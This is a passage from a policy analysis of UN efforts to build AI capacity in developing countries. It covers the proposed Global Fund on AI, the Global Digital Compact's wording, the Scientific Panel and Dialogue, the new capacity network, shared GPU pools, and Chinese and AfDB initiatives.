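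The Advisory Body and Guterres already accept part of the objection. The Advisory Body proposed shared centres rather than a large cluster for every country, and wanted the fund to support talent and data as well as compute. Guterres recommended that countries in tiers 0 and 1 supplement a small amount of local compute with cloud services and use pre-trained models. He argued that some local infrastructure is still critical because it gives a country reliable access and more independence. He also warned that cutting AI investment now would be short-sighted.

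His reply is less convincing on debt. Recipients would not have to repay the fund's grants, but they would probably have to keep the machines running after the fund closed. Guterres wanted the fund to be temporary and counted it as a success if countries became more eligible for development finance, much of which is loans. A country could therefore receive its first computers free and then borrow to replace them.

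The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on capacity-building the same month, and its findings support both sides. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found documented benefits from task-specific AI in health and agriculture, and more than one route to AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the panel's view that countries can adapt a language model at modest cost with open models, rented compute and carefully prepared local data. The panel considered data the most reusable investment and the most neglected. These findings weaken the case for buying machines first.

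But the panel also warned that adoption does not guarantee better results, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026). Models perform much worse in many African languages than in English or French, and in some languages with little training data, users can get around safety protections more easily. A health ministry that simply buys a successful English-language product may therefore find that it works less well and less safely in its citizens' languages. The panel recommended testing systems with native speakers, which is close to what the network's sandboxes would do. Rich countries have not solved this either, and Boechat cites OECD figures showing that only 39% of member countries require a risk assessment before a public body deploys AI.

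The survey of barriers supports a similar conclusion. Respondents rated lack of access to existing models at 3.93, well below lack of compute at 4.44 and difficulty collecting new data at 4.28. They saw running and adapting models as harder than getting access to them, and that work requires some compute as well as people and data. A fund that followed this evidence would first pay for local datasets, testing and training, and would rent or share computers until a country had enough steady work to justify buying its own.

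### Donors with something to sell

A company that gives the fund compute credits could also profit from its decisions. A company representative on the board might favour cloud services over local machines, or projects that use the company's own models. A ministry that begins with free credits may later become a paying customer. The United Nations report itself suggests that companies provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to emerging markets and "talent pools". Access to talent pools could mean hiring the people whose departure the survey identified as a barrier.

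Governments can have similar motives. A country that exports AI systems, such as the United States or China, might prefer its contribution to pay for its own companies' products.

Guterres proposed several safeguards. Independent technical panels would assess projects, and the steering committee would include UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries as well as donors. A separate advisory group would give civil society and smaller donors a voice, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would publish contributions and decisions, and countries would receive gifts in kind only if they asked for them. Both UN reports also favour systems that work with one another, which would make it easier for recipients to change suppliers.

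These safeguards would make favouritism easier to notice, but they leave gaps. Guterres wanted financial reports to give only the fund's overall spending, so outsiders might not learn how much went to each supplier. He also did not explain how to value in-kind contributions. A company could value its credits at full retail price, well above its cost of providing them, and expect as much influence as a foundation that gave the same sum in cash. Neither UN report includes a rule to stop donors from voting on projects that would use their own products.

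## What governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact and have done since

The experts' proposed network and fund needed governments to adopt them. On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which covers AI in the last of its five objectives. The compact includes several of the experts' ideas, some in much firmer language than others.

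### What the Compact asks of governments

The table lists the main passages on AI institutions, compute and money in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. Even "commit" creates only a political obligation in it, but a government that has committed to something will find it harder to back out than one that has merely encouraged others.

| Verb | What governments agreed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
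| "commit" | To establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance | The General Assembly |
| "will" | To use existing UN and other mechanisms to build skills and capacity in high-performance computing, and to promote cooperation on affordable compute | All governments, with no sum or deadline |
| "encourage" | Partnerships on training and on access to open models, data and compute | Anyone who wishes to |
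| "request" | Voluntary financing options for AI capacity-building | The Secretary-General |

Governments made their firmest commitments on the least expensive items, the panel and the dialogue. A panel needs some experts' time and a small staff, and a dialogue needs little more than a venue. Compute costs far more, and the commitment to "promote" affordable compute is loose enough that a government could meet it by holding a workshop.

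The wording on money is even further from what the experts wanted. The Advisory Body had recommended creating a fund. Governments asked Guterres to report on options that would "take into account" that recommendation, and committed themselves only to considering his report. They also specified voluntary finance, which avoided adding to the dues that every UN member must pay. And they called for more investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", so they did not expect to be the main donors. The adopted text does not show which governments preferred this wording.

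The Compact contains a stronger funding commitment outside its AI objective. Under the first objective, governments committed to increase funding by 2030 for digital public goods and digital public infrastructure, especially in developing countries. The Compact counts open AI models among the public goods, but the infrastructure includes any shared digital system that a society needs, so a government could keep this commitment without funding AI models or chips.

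The Compact does not mention the experts' capacity network. In it, governments did ask for a new UN technology office, which the General Assembly approved in December 2024. The new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened on 1 January 2025 and has since led the UN's work on the network and the financing options.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. Delegates went through a first draft and four revisions between March and July 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). They disagreed about what the Dialogue should lead to. Under the third revision, it was to lead to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the fourth reduced this to a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, resolution 79/325 of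 26 August 2025, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments to agree on "common understandings". Governments can therefore take part with little risk of having to sign new rules.

The resolution gave the Panel 40 members and asked it for one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue meets annually for up to two days. The UN has to support both from existing resources, and help with travel for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions.

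The UN General Assembly (2025) included capacity gaps among the Dialogue's topics and repeated the Compact's wording about high-performance computing. Governments therefore have a regular place to discuss compute, but the Dialogue has no compute to distribute.

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members to three-year terms on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *News and Resources*. They serve in a personal capacity, as the Advisory Body's members did. They chose as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel published the preliminary report cited earlier on 1 July and plans its first full report for 2027.

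Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the Panel's main difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments need assessments that recognise political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and a body that fails to balance the two loses its authority. Capacity-building is a good test of this balance, because the Panel may have to tell governments to fund data and skills before the computing hardware they would prefer to announce. In its November brief on capacity-building, the Panel came close to doing so.

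Governments, companies, academics and civil society attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres named capacity as one of his four priorities there, alongside safety, human rights and transparency (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). In November he said that it had been the first discussion of AI for 111 of the countries that took part, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He was probably thinking of the summits and expert groups that deal specifically with AI, which have mostly invited richer countries. He cannot have meant every UN debate, since all 193 members could take part in adopting the two AI resolutions of 2024.

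The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. The General Assembly will then review the whole Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens that September, and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The current Panel members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could change the Panel's mandate before then.

### The American position

The United States led the drafting of the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, but by September 2026 it was warning against a larger UN role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

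The Center, a research institute at New York University, also described a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. So the Trump administration does not reject all cooperation on AI, but it seems to prefer small agreements to ones that include every UN member.

This makes a large American contribution to a UN fund less likely, which matters because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. It does not directly block a fund, because contributions would be voluntary and American companies could contribute without their government.

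### What happened to the fund

Guterres answered the governments' request with his financing report of July 2025. The UN's tracking page for this part of the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, lists the submission of that report as the only milestone and marks it "completed". By this measure the UN has done what governments asked, although no country has received anything.

The General Assembly had a chance to go further in December 2025, when it reviewed the results of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on internet access and digital development that began in the early 2000s. In its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments encouraged partnerships on compute in the same words as in the Compact. The paragraphs on AI do not mention the fund. In them, governments asked UN agencies to map their existing AI training and fill the gaps, partly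 through fellowships for government officials. Elsewhere in the document, governments invited a task force to recommend better ways of financing digital development in general, with results due in 2027.

In February 2026, Guterres nevertheless called for a Global Fund on AI in New Delhi, in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. His target was $3 billion, the top of the range in his own report. He said that the General Assembly had "encouraged" him to do this, though it had only requested options.

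He also said that $3 billion was less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company. That is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. If the biggest American technology companies spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, as Carnegie forecast, they will take less than two days, on average, to spend $3 billion.

In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). On 23 November a UN News report carried by allAfrica still described the fund as his proposal. No donor seems to have announced a contribution. The $3 billion is therefore a target and should not count as money available to developing countries.

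According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, so inattention does not explain the lack of progress. Part of the problem may be that donors cannot easily pledge money to a fund that has no board or rules, while governments have little reason to negotiate the rules before anyone offers money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking.

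### The network that now exists

The network has progressed further, although the Compact never mentioned it. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the experts' idea at an event during the General Assembly's 2025 session. At the event, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, invited governments to consider creating centres and offered to include them in a UN-supported network. This would make it easier to arrange in-kind contributions from universities and others, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*.

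The network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue. Its full name is the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. It had nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). Institutions from twelve countries signed the cooperation framework at the ceremony:

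- Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya and Senegal in Africa;
- Cambodia, China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Viet Nam in Asia;
- Brazil and Germany.

The African Union signed too. Twelve days later Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres, so some nominees had probably not yet joined.

No American institution was among these signatories, but China has had a large part in shaping the network. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai says it led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules. The center has an interest in stressing its role, and it also names institutions from Senegal and India as partners in setting up the network. But whoever drafts the rules can influence which projects come first and whose courses and software the other members use.

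The members next plan to develop shared courses, promote wider use of open computing and data infrastructure, and exchange research, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the launch. Fudan did not say how many chips the members would share or who would pay for them. The team with the farming assistant could reasonably hope for training or advice from such a network, but could not yet count on three days of computing time.

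The UN has also begun helping countries write the national AI strategies on which Guterres's plan for donated compute depends. In September 2026 the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies introduced an online guide that takes a government from an initial mandate to a costed strategy. Lesotho is the first country to use it, according to the office's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026). Lesotho is starting with the question of how to get compute when energy and water are scarce. Using machines in another country might well be a good answer.

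### The Bridgetown proposal for shared chips

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported the proposal and the summit's Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. As Xinhua reported them, neither includes a sum or names a host for a pool.

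The idea resembles the experts' regional centres, and it need not be expensive. At the earlier illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, a pool of 1,000 chips would cost $30 million. If the chips were in use half the time, they could do about 7,600 jobs a year the size of the farming project, which needed eight chips for three days. Five such pools would cost $150 million, or 5% of the $3 billion target, not counting buildings, electricity and staff.

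The same pool would be of little use for training the largest models, since the $70 million training run discussed earlier would occupy all 1,000 chips for more than two and a half years. Regional pools therefore suit governments that want to adapt and run models, but not those that hope to compete with the leading developers.

Shared pools would also leave the question of control open, since a country would depend on its neighbour's power supply and politics. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was concerned about a different kind of control. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for a company's AI models in an emergency, she said the right to stop using them should be a condition of the sale. A country needs the power to cut off a service that has become dangerous as well as protection against losing one it relies on. A shared pool would provide at most that protection.

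### Offers from China and the African Development Bank

China supports the UN network and has also set up its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including 10 African and 12 Asian states, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It is based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, though Guterres attended the signing. Brazil, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan are founding members and also have institutions in the UN network, so governments evidently do not feel they must choose between the two.

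The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. Shared equally among the 134 countries in Oweke's former bloc, that would be about seven places a year each, which could make a real difference to a small ministry but is much less than a national programme would need. The promise is easier to check than most because it has a number and a deadline. It covers only training, not compute, and Xi's figure is for places, not money.

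The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a larger plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. In October 2026 they were moving it into implementation, beginning with five countries, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. They aim to "mobilise" the money, which in development banks' usage usually includes loans and private investment they hope to attract, as well as their own spending. A country could receive a share of the total and still owe most of it to a lender. The headline sum, like Guterres's $3 billion, remains an aim until the partners publish signed agreements for those five countries.
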